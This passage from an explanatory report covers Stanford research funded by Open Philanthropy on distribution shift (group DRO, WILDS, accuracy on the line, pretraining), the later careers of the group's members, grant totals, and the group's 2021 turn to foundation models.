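where ordinary training would minimise the average loss over all the examples. Only the largest group loss appears here because a mixture's loss is an average of its groups' losses. No mixture can therefore be worse than the worst group on its own.

To train a model this way, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, with the weights adding up to 1. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a chosen step size, and divides all the weights by their total. It then updates the model as usual, but counts each example in proportion to its group's weight.

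Suppose two groups each have weight 0.5, and the model's losses on them are 0.2 and 1.2. With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.5 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.61 and 0.5 × e^1.2 ≈ 1.66 before normalization. Dividing each by their sum, 2.27, gives new weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. A second update with the same losses would move them to about 0.12 and 0.88. In practice the losses change, because the model is now learning mostly from the second group. If the second group's loss falls below the first's, the weights start to move back.

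Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier version of the method, which trained on whichever group had the highest loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. Changing the group weights gradually also let them prove that the method approaches the best solution at a known rate, but only for convex problems, where training can't get stuck at a worse one. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the evidence there is experimental. The method adds less than 5 per cent to the running time.

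### Why it needed strong regularisation

With ordinary settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent, but left it at 41.1 on CelebA and moved it only from 65.7 to 66.4 on MultiNLI. The networks had enough parameters to classify almost every training example correctly, including those in the rare groups. Group DRO minimises the largest group loss, so it has almost nothing left to correct once the training loss on every group is close to zero, and the failures appear only on new examples.

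A toy example in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model can be perfect on a rare group in training but poor on new examples from it. Each training example has an easy but spurious feature, a harder feature that always gives the right answer, and 1,200 columns of random noise. The ordinary model uses the easy feature for the majority and recognises the few exceptions by their noise. New exceptions have different noise, so the model gets them wrong.

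Regularisation techniques stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried a penalty on large parameters, made 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual, and early stopping, which ends training after one or a few passes through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, with ordinary training first in each pair and group DRO second.

| | Usual settings | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
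|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 / 76.9 | 21.3 / 84.6 | 6.7 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 / 41.1 | 37.8 / 86.7 | 25.0 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 / 66.4 | no gain | 66.0 / 77.7 |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse for the rare groups on both image datasets. When a model can't fit all its training data, ordinary training sacrifices accuracy on the rare groups because they hardly affect the average. Group DRO instead sacrifices some average accuracy to do better on the rare groups. Researchers had believed that large networks needed little regularisation because they do well on average without it, but these results showed that the same is not true for the worst group.

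Even with regularisation, the model's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss during training, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds about 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7.

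### How much better than simple upweighting?

A simpler remedy, called upweighting, is to show the model every group equally often, so that the group of 56 waterbirds on land appears in training as often as the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues compared upweighting with ordinary training and group DRO, choosing the settings for each method that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on separate validation data.

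| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA, average | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA, worst group | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI, average | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, upweighting brought most of the improvement, and group DRO added three to six points. The choice between the two methods mattered a lot only on MultiNLI, where upweighting did worse than doing nothing because it overemphasised the rarest group and lowered the model's accuracy on the others.

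Upweighting fixes the group weights in advance, while group DRO sets them according to the model's loss on each group. In a convex problem, some set of fixed weights always gives the same solution as DRO. Sagawa and colleagues showed that this can fail in non-convex problems, using an example with two data points and a single parameter. One parameter value keeps the loss on both points at or below 0.6, but for any fixed weights, the weighted average loss is lowest at a different value, where one point has a loss of 1.0.

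Group DRO's main drawback is that every training example needs a group label, so the researcher must know beforehand which spurious correlation to guard against and often has to pay people to label it. Sagawa and colleagues tested how exact the labels had to be. On CelebA they replaced "male" with the related label "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant ones, such as "eyeglasses", which produced 64 groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9 per cent, below the 86.7 achieved with the right labels but well above the 37.8 from ordinary training.

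The research "was funded by an Open Philanthropy Project Award", according to the paper's acknowledgements. They also list money from the Toyota Research Institute, a Stanford fellowship for Shiori Sagawa and a Facebook fellowship for Pang Wei Koh. The paper appeared in 2019, about halfway through the first large grant.

### Later tests with simpler methods

Idrissi and colleagues, working mainly at Facebook AI Research and French and Canadian universities, asked whether the more elaborate methods were necessary. They tested each method with up to 50 combinations of settings on the same three datasets and on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments. The simplest method was subsampling, which throws away data until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images.

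| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Upweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Group DRO had a clear lead only on MultiNLI. Subsampling was also much faster, taking 5 minutes for each pass through the data, while group DRO took 39. Ordinary training scored more than 20 points higher on Waterbirds and 30 points higher on CelebA than it had in the 2019 comparison. The wider search for good settings probably explains much of this improvement. If so, part of group DRO's original lead came from a weak baseline.

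Idrissi and colleagues still needed group labels for all the methods, because they chose each method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Labeling only the validation data requires fewer labels, since it is usually much smaller than the training data, but it still requires knowing the groups.

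In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) of New York University found that ordinary training does less damage than the low scores suggest. They trained networks on Waterbirds and then tested them on the same birds against a plain grey background. A network with 73.8 per cent worst-group accuracy on the normal test images scored 93.7 per cent on the grey ones. Another network, which had seen no mismatched birds in training, scored 38.4 per cent on the normal images and 94 per cent on the grey ones.

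These networks had learned what waterbirds and landbirds look like, but they gave too much weight to the background when it didn't match the bird. Most of a network turns the image into a list of features, and its last layer combines the features into a score for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced only the last layer, fitting the new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 92.9 per cent, compared with 91.4 reported for group DRO. The method was also slightly ahead on CivilComments, slightly behind on CelebA, and three points behind on MultiNLI. It has one setting to tune and takes minutes on one graphics processor.

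Training a new last layer on a small balanced set doesn't always work. In one experiment, each training image joined a simple picture of a digit to a harder photograph of a car or truck, and the digit always predicted the correct answer. The network relied on the digit alone, and its features held too little information about the vehicle for a new last layer to recover it well. When the digit was right only 99 per cent of the time, the features were good enough for the method to work. The method also requires group labels for the balanced set.

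Sagawa and colleagues identified a real and common failure, and their measure of it, worst-group accuracy, became standard in this line of research. Their training method has held up less well, because simpler methods match it on most of the datasets they and others used.

### WILDS: shifts from real applications

Waterbirds is artificial, as were most tests of distribution shift at the time. Researchers recoloured handwritten digits, added noise to photographs, or trained models on cartoons and tested them on photos. Success on such tests often fails to carry over to real applications. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collected ten datasets in which the shift arises naturally. Its 23 authors included ecologists, biologists and crop scientists as well as Liang and other machine-learning researchers.

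The ten tasks are identifying animals in wildlife camera photographs, finding tumours in tissue slides, recognising which gene an experimenter has altered in a cell, predicting how molecules behave in laboratory tests, finding wheat heads in photographs of fields, spotting toxic comments, classifying land use from satellite images, estimating wealth from satellite images, predicting the star rating of a product review, and completing computer code. Each example has a label for its "domain", such as the hospital, camera or country it came from.

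WILDS covers two kinds of shift. In domain generalisation, the test data comes from domains that are absent from training. For example, a model trained on slides from some hospitals is tested on slides from a new one. In subpopulation shift, the domains are the same, but the test measures accuracy on the one the model handles worst, as in Waterbirds. Four of the ten datasets combine the two. The satellite task, for instance, uses test images from later years and measures accuracy in the region where the model does worst.

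Koh and colleagues had three requirements for a dataset in WILDS. The shift had to greatly reduce performance and reflect a real use that experts in the field cared about. The training data also had to contain enough variety and information about domains for a model to have some chance of learning to handle the shift.

The fall in performance caused by a shift is hard to measure. A model trained on European wheat fields might do worse on North American ones because of the shift, or because wheat heads are harder to pick out in the North American photographs, for instance because the plants stand closer together. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues separated the two by training a second model on a mixture that included some of the test regions and comparing both models on the same test images. For the remaining datasets they used simpler comparisons, such as testing the model on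 new images from its own training domains.

The table shows three of the datasets. "In distribution" is the comparison score without the shift, and "out of distribution" is the score with it. The last column gives the best result from the three existing methods tested.

| Task | Measure | In distribution | Out of distribution | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, new cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
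| Tumours, new hospital | Accuracy (%) | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | Accuracy (%) | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |

Macro F1 is a score out of 100 that weights every species equally, so a model can't do well by recognising only the common ones. The tumour model correctly classified 93 per cent of slides from hospitals in its training data, but only 70 per cent from a new hospital. Guessing would get 50 per cent right.

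The three existing methods, CORAL, IRM and group DRO, all use the domain labels. CORAL trains the network to produce features with similar averages and correlations in every domain. IRM, short for invariant risk minimisation, trains it to produce features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. None of the three reliably beat ordinary training on the nine datasets that involve new domains, and several did much worse. On the animal photographs, group DRO scored 23.9 against 31.0 for ordinary training.

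Group DRO did help on the toxic comments, the only pure case of subpopulation shift, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0 to 70.0 per cent, still far below the 92.2 per cent average. The method reweights groups already in the training data, so it has no obvious way to prepare a model for a hospital missing from that data. Koh and colleagues thought that methods designed for new domains, and for training data that covers many domains, could do better.

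Koh and colleagues chose datasets for WILDS on which models did much worse under a shift, so the benchmark can't show how often distribution shifts harm performance. They also looked at several shifts that did little harm. Models for recognising which kinds of object appear in driving scenes performed well despite changes of weather, time and place. A model trained on records of people whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon was less accurate for some races and places, but training it on those groups specifically made no difference, so distribution shift was not the cause. Koh and colleagues suspected that biased policing had made the data itself less reliable.

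Open Philanthropy was one of many supporters of WILDS. According to the acknowledgements, which give no amounts, an "Open Philanthropy Project Award" and a National Science Foundation grant funded the project. Many others are also thanked, including the US military research agency DARPA, Amazon, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase. Several authors had fellowships of their own.

### Adding data without labels

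Hospitals and satellites produce far more images than anyone can label, so a natural next step was to let models learn from the unlabelled ones. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets and tested several methods of learning from them in more than 600 experiments. Some methods have a model label the new examples and then train on those labels. Others first train the model on a made-up task that needs no labels, such as filling in missing words.

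Most of the methods did no better than ordinary training. The clear successes were on tumours and satellite images of land use, where the extra images came from the test hospital or the test years. For tumours, a method called SwAV raised accuracy in the new hospital from 82.0 to 91.4 per cent, close to the 92.3 per cent it reached in the familiar hospitals. Part of the improvement over the 2020 result came from the simpler step of randomly altering the training images, including their colours, which raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 70.8 to 82.0 per cent.

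The gain on land use was smaller, with accuracy in the worst region rising from 34.8 to 37.8 per cent. Ordinary training on the same extra images with their true labels reached 58.7 per cent, so the images contained much useful information that the methods failed to extract. The methods did not improve results on text, molecules or wheat. Many rely on altering an image without changing its meaning, and nobody had equally good ways of altering a sentence or a molecule.

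### Accuracy on the line

If special methods rarely help, the best way to make a model robust may be to make it more accurate in general. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a good deal of support for this in *Accuracy on the Line*. The paper was a collaboration between Liang's group, researchers at Berkeley and others, and an Open Philanthropy award funded it, according to its acknowledgements. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data.

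On many datasets the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. For the WILDS satellite images, the line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation between 162 models. Training a model for longer, on more data of the same kind or with different settings moved it along the line but rarely off it. Every model lost accuracy under the shift, but models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data, by a predictable amount.

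To get straight lines, Miller and colleagues rescaled the accuracies with the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve. The rescaling stretches the top of the scale, so that a step from 98 to 99 per cent counts for more than one from 70 to 71. They also offered a simple model of why the line appears. Imagine two classes as two round clouds of points in a space of very many dimensions. A shift moves the clouds so that the distance between them is α times what it was, multiplies their width by γ, and pushes them in a random direction. For any linear classifier that does not depend on that random direction,

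probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(familiar accuracy)

and the error in this approximation shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Take α = 0.7 and γ = 1. A classifier with 97.7 per cent accuracy on familiar data has a probit of 2, which becomes 1.4, or about 92 per cent accuracy. A classifier with 84.1 per cent has a probit of 1, which becomes 0.7, or about 76 per cent. Both lie on the same line, although one loses six points and the other eight.

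Because of this finding, a method now has to put the model above the line to show a real gain in robustness. A method that raises accuracy on shifted data may only be moving the model along the line, as any other improvement would. Miller and colleagues noted that adversarial training, DRO and several other techniques had not improved on ordinary training for a number of real shifts, including the satellite images.

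The tumour slides were an important exception. They showed no clear line, and models with 95 per cent accuracy in familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 to 95 per cent in a new one. A hospital could learn almost nothing from ordinary test scores about which of these models was safe to use. Adding random noise to photographs also broke the pattern. The fit was much better when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, which agrees with the cloud model.

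Later work has found cases where the relationship reverses. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant "nuisance" features can together be enough to make the more accurate models do worse under a shift. They proved that, for a linear model, these conditions can lead to a large error on shifted data. The toy example from Idrissi and colleagues suggests a likely reason, since a model that uses irrelevant features to fit noisy examples will do worse when those features change.

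Where the linear trend holds, companies competing to build more accurate models will also make them more robust, so there is less need for a funder like Open Philanthropy to pay for research on robustness. The need is greatest where the trend fails, and the tumour slides show that it can fail in a setting where mistakes matter. No one can yet tell in advance which shifts will follow the trend, although Miller and colleagues named this as a question for future research.

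### Does pretraining help?

By 2021 most researchers no longer trained models from scratch. They took a model already trained on a large, broad collection of data and fine-tuned it, which means giving it a smaller amount of additional training on their own task. Liang's group centred its work on this approach when it turned to foundation models that year, so it matters whether broad pretraining also protects against distribution shift.

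Pretraining alone doesn't solve the problem. In the 2019 experiments on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues started from pretrained models, and these still failed on the rare groups. Two years later, Sagawa and colleagues extended WILDS and found that many of the models they tested still did badly on shifted data, even though these had started from networks pretrained on ImageNet or from versions of BERT, a language model that Google had trained on books and Wikipedia.

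Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. On the satellite images, the pretrained models stayed on the same line as the others, so they were more accurate but not more robust. On the animal photographs, they followed a different line. The researchers guessed that ImageNet's photographs from many angles prepare a model for cameras in new positions, but are less useful for satellite images, which are always taken from above. If this is right, pretraining helps when the broad data happens to include the kind of variation that the model will later encounter.

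Fine-tuning may also undo some of the benefit. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet models, without fine-tuning, on CIFAR-10 and on a newer set collected in the same way. These models lost less accuracy between the two sets than models trained on CIFAR-10 did. Fine-tuned models showed the usual relationship between accuracy on the two sets. A concurrent study by another team found that models gained accuracy but lost this extra robustness as fine-tuning went on.

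Research on retraining last layers suggests why pretrained models can look worse than they are. Kirichenko and colleagues tested how much a network trained on ImageNet relied on an object's texture instead of its shape, which is what people mostly use. When texture and shape disagreed, the network went by shape 21 per cent of the time. Retraining only the last layer, on images with the texture removed, raised this to 34 per cent. Training the whole network on such images raised it to 81 per cent, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76 to 60 per cent. The pretrained network therefore already contained some of the useful information, and making better use of it took little computation, but much of the reliance on texture came from earlier layers.

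The best results came from pretraining on data close to the eventual use. SwAV, the method that nearly closed the gap on tumour slides, had been pretrained on unlabelled slides from the new hospital. The same approach failed on wealth estimates from satellite images, even with unlabelled images from the test countries, and extra pretraining on unlabelled reviews and comments did not improve results on the text datasets. All these experiments date from 2022 or earlier and used models that are tiny by current standards, so they are weak evidence about how today's language models handle unfamiliar data. Liang's group later tested language models for robustness directly, as part of HELM.

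## Where the students and postdocs went

Students and postdocs wrote most of the group's papers on certificates and distribution shift. Open Philanthropy wanted to bring researchers into the field as much as it wanted the papers, and it planned to base renewal of Liang's grant partly on how many students the grant had brought in.

Open Philanthropy also had a recent reason to think that students do better under a professor's supervision, which Liang's students would have. In 2016 its technical advisers reviewed papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Open Philanthropy summarised their view of the total output as roughly what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in that time.

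### Ten careers

Seven of the ten people in the table co-wrote papers that acknowledge Open Philanthropy's funding. The other three, Jia, Santurkar and Tsipras, received awards from Open Philanthropy in August 2021. In the last column, "safety" means work on the dangers of advanced AI, such as systems that pursue the wrong goals. "Reliability" means making today's systems accurate and predictable, and "model building" means making more capable ones.

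| Person | Role in the group | Posts since, current one last | Main subject now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Doctoral student | OpenAI; associate professor at Berkeley and chief executive of Transluce | Safety |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Doctoral student | Postdoc at Berkeley; assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon | Reliability |
| Pang Wei Koh | Doctoral student | Assistant professor at the University of Washington, also at the Allen Institute for AI | Reliability |
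| Robin Jia | Doctoral student | Visiting researcher at Facebook; assistant professor at the University of Southern California | Reliability |
| Tatsunori Hashimoto | Postdoc | Assistant professor at Stanford | Reliability and evaluation |
| Shiori Sagawa | Doctoral student | Research scientist at OpenAI | Unclear |
| Ananya Kumar | Doctoral student | Research lead at OpenAI; research lead at TBD Labs, part of Meta | Model building |
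| Michael Xie | Doctoral student | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Shibani Santurkar | Postdoc | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Early-career researcher | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Five of the seven people with confirmed posts are professors, and two work at companies that build leading models. Steinhardt is the only clear safety researcher. According to Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*, his main aim is to make machine-learning systems reliable and aligned with human values. He also co-founded Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds open tools for understanding advanced AI systems. MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt* lists him as a mentor in its programme for new safety researchers, on subjects including monitoring AI systems and studying misalignment. Open Philanthropy named his Berkeley lab in its guidance for fellowship applicants as one of the groups working on alignment,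 along with teams at DeepMind and OpenAI.

The other professors have stayed closer to what they did at Stanford. Schmidt Sciences' page on Aditi Raghunathan describes an interest in robust systems that come with guarantees, which was the subject of the 2018 certificates. Raghunathan's subjects have since changed with the technology, and Carnegie Mellon University lists a June 2026 paper on hardening benchmarks for AI agents. Koh describes a group that tries to make AI more useful, responsible and reliable, and that hopes to see it used in areas such as scientific discovery and medical advice.

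Jia wrote a doctoral thesis on robust language systems and now studies how large language models work and where they fail. One recent project, with cancer doctors, found that models did not challenge false assumptions in patients' questions. Two others concern removing knowledge from a model after training and teaching models to understand dangerous text without producing it. A strict definition of AI safety might exclude the cancer project but would more likely include the other two.

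Hashimoto's early work addressed the main drawback of group DRO, its need for group labels. He describes methods that protect every subgroup above a certain size, for cases where the labels are too expensive or collecting them would invade people's privacy.

Sagawa and Kumar left for industry. Sagawa lists OpenAI as employer but doesn't describe the job, so it could be safety work, model building or neither. The Org's *Ananya Kumar* lists a post at OpenAI from July 2023 to October 2025 and one at Meta from November 2025. Before the doctorate, Kumar was a research engineer at DeepMind, where the work included machine-learning safety, so the career went in roughly the opposite direction from the one that training safety researchers is meant to produce.

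### Steinhardt as student and adviser

Steinhardt was advising Open Philanthropy well before it funded his supervisor, Liang. Coefficient Giving's *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015) records a conversation from that August, 21 months before the first large grant to Liang, and lists Steinhardt's second title as "Science Advisor, Open Philanthropy Project". The staff asked him whether some computer-security research might matter little at the time but a great deal once AI was more advanced, and might need decades of work.

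By 2016 Jacob Steinhardt was one of four advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers, with Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The four had just written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with two other researchers, and MIRI (2016) noted that Open Philanthropy had said it was interested in funding related work. One of the paper's problems was distribution shift, which later took up much of the Stanford group's time. So a member of Liang's group was helping to shape Open Philanthropy's view of useful safety research before it gave the group a safety grant.

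Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was Liang's doctoral student. If he was one of the two unnamed advisers who reviewed Liang's proposal, he helped judge a grant to his own supervisor, but he may equally have stood aside. Open Philanthropy's page on the grant does not mention the relationship, and an outsider could learn of it only by comparing that page with other public ones, such as the page on the MIRI grant.

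Open Philanthropy had disclosed more about a similar tie the year before. It had asked MIRI for recent papers partly because older ones might have involved Christiano, writing that it wanted to minimise "any confusion or conflicts of interest". It also commissioned reviews of MIRI's work from eight outside academics, but reported none for Liang's. Liang's work may have needed outside reviewers less, since it went through the field's usual conferences, whereas few people could judge MIRI's.

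The same question comes up with the $1,111,000 grant to Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley. Dewey investigated that grant too, and Open Philanthropy's page on it doesn't mention that Steinhardt had advised the funder. An older Hertz Foundation profile describes him as both an assistant professor and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. By 2023, Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt* described his work for Open Philanthropy as past. It is unclear whether he was still an adviser when Open Philanthropy made the Berkeley grant.

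Open Philanthropy judged the group's success in training safety researchers partly by the opinions of its own advisers, and one of those advisers, Steinhardt, was among the group's most successful former students. This is not evidence that the grants were undeserved, and Steinhardt's record in the field would have made him an obvious candidate for any safety funder.

### Later money from Open Philanthropy

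Open Philanthropy gave awards to Steinhardt, Raghunathan and Jia in their new posts, and two more to Steinhardt's lab. The table also includes Hashimoto's grant.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, Berkeley | $1,111,000 | Students working on robustness, learning human values and related topics |
| Steinhardt, Berkeley | $100,000 | Running the lab |
| Steinhardt, Berkeley | $2,587,634 | Computing power |
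| Raghunathan, Berkeley | $87,829 | Postdoctoral research on robustness |
| Raghunathan, Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Research on adversarial examples |
| Jia, University of Southern California | $320,000 | Robustness and distribution shift |
| Hashimoto, Stanford | $880,000 | Testing AI agents' ideas for research |
| **Total** | **$5,429,698** | |

That is about four times the 2017 grant, though Steinhardt's lab accounts for 70 per cent of the total. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* dates the computing award to May 2025. That award alone is nearly twice what Open Philanthropy gave Liang in 2017 for four years of research. Safety research on large models needs far more computing than certifying a network with 500 hidden units did.

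The total leaves out Hashimoto's share of the $14,459,002 that Open Philanthropy gave to at least 24 researchers in April 2022 for alignment work on deep learning. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Hashimoto under "truthful and honest AI" but gives no individual amounts.

A Stanford study followed on AI-generated research ideas, the subject of Hashimoto's $880,000 grant. Earlier work had found that judges sometimes rate language models' ideas as more novel than experts' ideas. Since an idea can sound novel and still fail in practice, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas and compared the results.

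The awards to Raghunathan and Jia are easier to read as support for a new lab, since a new professor has few students and little money. Even so, Open Philanthropy was one of several funders. ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan* also lists Schmidt Futures, Apple and Google, and Jia reports funding from Google, Amazon, Cisco and the National Science Foundation.

Former members of Liang's group are now among the professors who can host students interested in safety, as Dewey's plan required. Jia's group lists eight doctoral students, and three of its four listed alumni, all former undergraduates, have gone on to doctorates elsewhere. Open Philanthropy gave one of its AI fellowships to Meena Jagadeesan, a Berkeley student whom Steinhardt co-advised, for work on the economic and social effects of machine learning.

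### How much the grant can take credit for

A good career after a grant is weak evidence that the grant caused it, and it is weaker here because at least four of the ten were already doctoral students at Stanford when the funding began in July 2017. Steinhardt had been there since at least 2015, and Jia had published with Liang in 2016. Raghunathan was in the second year of the doctorate in 2018 and Koh in the third, according to Facebook Research's *Pang Wei Koh*. The grant can't have drawn these four to Stanford, though it may have affected what they worked on there.

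Steinhardt, Raghunathan, Koh and Sagawa also had their own fellowships. Raghunathan held one from Google and one from Open Philanthropy, and Sagawa had an Apple scholarship, according to the University of Waterloo's *Distributionally Robust Machine Learning*. A student with a full fellowship costs a supervisor little, so the grant may have paid mainly for people without one. Open Philanthropy's page on the grant does not name the three students it expected to support.

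The choice of people also makes the results look better than they were. Nearly everyone in the table either wrote a paper successful enough to discuss or won a competitive award. A student who was funded by the grant, published little and left research would not appear. Stanford's computer science department also chooses from very strong applicants, many of whom would have become professors or joined OpenAI regardless of who funded their doctorates.

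On the most favourable reading, about $335,000 a year helped to train a cohort that now runs five university labs and one non-profit. The labs teach students and work on problems that Open Philanthropy cared about in 2017. Open Philanthropy counted adversarial robustness as a means to AI safety, so by its own definition most of the professors entered the field. Sagawa and Kumar may also have brought an understanding of how models fail to companies that need it. The money may also have made safety a respectable subject for students in a leading group, an effect that would not show up in acknowledgements.

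A sceptic would say that Open Philanthropy paid part of the cost of an excellent machine-learning group and got the careers such a group usually produces. Steinhardt is the only person in the table who clearly works on safety. He was advising Open Philanthropy on the subject two years before the grant and had his own fellowships, so on this view he was more a cause of the grant than a result of it. Raghunathan, Koh and Jia do reliability research of a kind that Google, Facebook and the National Science Foundation also fund. Kumar went on to help build more capable models at two of the companies whose progress worries safety funders.

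The sceptical reading is the better account of who these people became, but it is less convincing about what they worked on. Koh's 2018 fellowship profile mentions interpretable and reliable models, especially for biomedicine, and Sagawa came from biology and a job at D. E. Shaw Research. Both then spent years on distribution shift, in papers that acknowledge Open Philanthropy's funding. That work included a benchmark with tumour slides, so the topic may have suited their biomedical interests anyway. Comparing them with Liang's other students from the same years would help separate the two explanations, but it would require knowing who was paid from which grant.

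## The turn to foundation models in 2021

The last of the three main papers on distribution shift came out in the summer of 2021. By then Liang was already involved in another project, which had started as an attempt to copy GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020.

In Potts and Yu's *Podcast episode* (2022), Rishi Bommasani, then a doctoral student at Stanford, described an effort to build GPT-3 at the university. Chris Ré, another Stanford computer scientist, proposed it in the winter of 2020–21, and Liang joined him. The team planned to reproduce the older and smaller GPT-2 first, as a warm-up. That took six or seven months, and in April 2022 the team was still working on the largest version. GPT-2 comes in sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-3 has 175 billion.

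The Stanford team had difficulty keeping training stable. Every run seemed to work at the smallest size, but at 355 million parameters some runs crashed because the numbers inside the network suddenly grew out of control. The small models would have crashed too if the team had trained them for longer. Doing one step of the calculation at higher precision than the rest was part of the fix, though nobody had a principled explanation for it. Other developers had found their own fixes but left them out of their papers. The Stanford team shared its lessons through a project called Mistral, which is unrelated to the French company of that name.

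In March 2021 an informal group of students and faculty began meeting to discuss foundation models. Its members' fields included law, healthcare, ethics and economics, and they often misunderstood one another. The group became the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. CRFM launched on 18 August 2021 with a 212-page report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021). More than 100 people wrote its 26 sections. Liang conceived the report and led the writing with Bommasani.

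### Emergence and homogenization

The Stanford report is built around two ideas, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from its training instead of from explicit design. Homogenization means that people build more and more applications in the same way, and eventually from the same model. Bommasani and colleagues describe the history of AI since the 1990s as an increase in both.

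| Stage | What emerges from training | What becomes the same everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | How to perform the task | The learning algorithm, such as logistic regression |
| Deep learning | The features of the input that matter | The network's design, such as the convolutional network |
| Foundation models | Abilities nobody trained for | The model itself, such as GPT-3 |

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" uses in-context learning as its main example of emergence. GPT-3 could take on a new task from a description in a prompt, without further training. Its developers had not specifically trained it to do this or expected it to. GPT-2, which had about a hundredth of the parameters, had shown only limited signs of the ability.

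Their example of homogenization is Google's BERT, released in 2018, which learned by filling in missing words, as in "I like ___ sprouts". The answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything and the training data can be enormous. Before 2019, such training was one subfield of language research. By 2021, almost every leading language system was adapted from BERT or one of a few similar models, and Google's search engine used BERT too.

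With homogenization, an improvement to the shared model improves everything built on it, but flaws spread the same way. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, responds to written words as well as to objects. Bommasani and colleagues imagine a self-driving car built on such a model mistaking a billboard with the word "green" for a green light. They also point out that a shared model could be a "choke point" for security, since a developer who made it resistant to attack might protect every application at once. Emergence makes either outcome hard to predict, because nobody fully knows what the shared model can do or how it fails.

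The centre chose the new name to describe this role. "Language model" was too narrow, because some of the models handle images, proteins or computer code. "Pretrained model" and "self-supervised model" described the technique but not its effect on society. "General-purpose model" did not convey that the models are unfinished and need adapting. According to Bommasani and Liang's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (Stanford HAI, 2021), the centre also considered "base model", "platform model", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model", and held a tournament between the candidates. "Foundation" won because a foundation is incomplete by itself and dangerous if badly built. The researchers said they did not know whether these foundations could be trusted.

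### The sections on robustness and AI safety

The section on distribution shift is much more hopeful than the group's earlier results, and describes foundation models as a particularly promising route to robustness. CLIP and a standard image network both scored 76 per cent on ImageNet, but CLIP did 6 points better on a newer version of the test and 35 points better on sketches of the same objects. Adversarial training, invariant risk minimisation and larger networks had made little difference on such tests. The section also describes how a foundation model might estimate poverty from satellite images. The model would learn first from unlabelled images of the whole world, then from labelled examples in Nigeria, and finally make estimates for Malawi, where labels are scarce.

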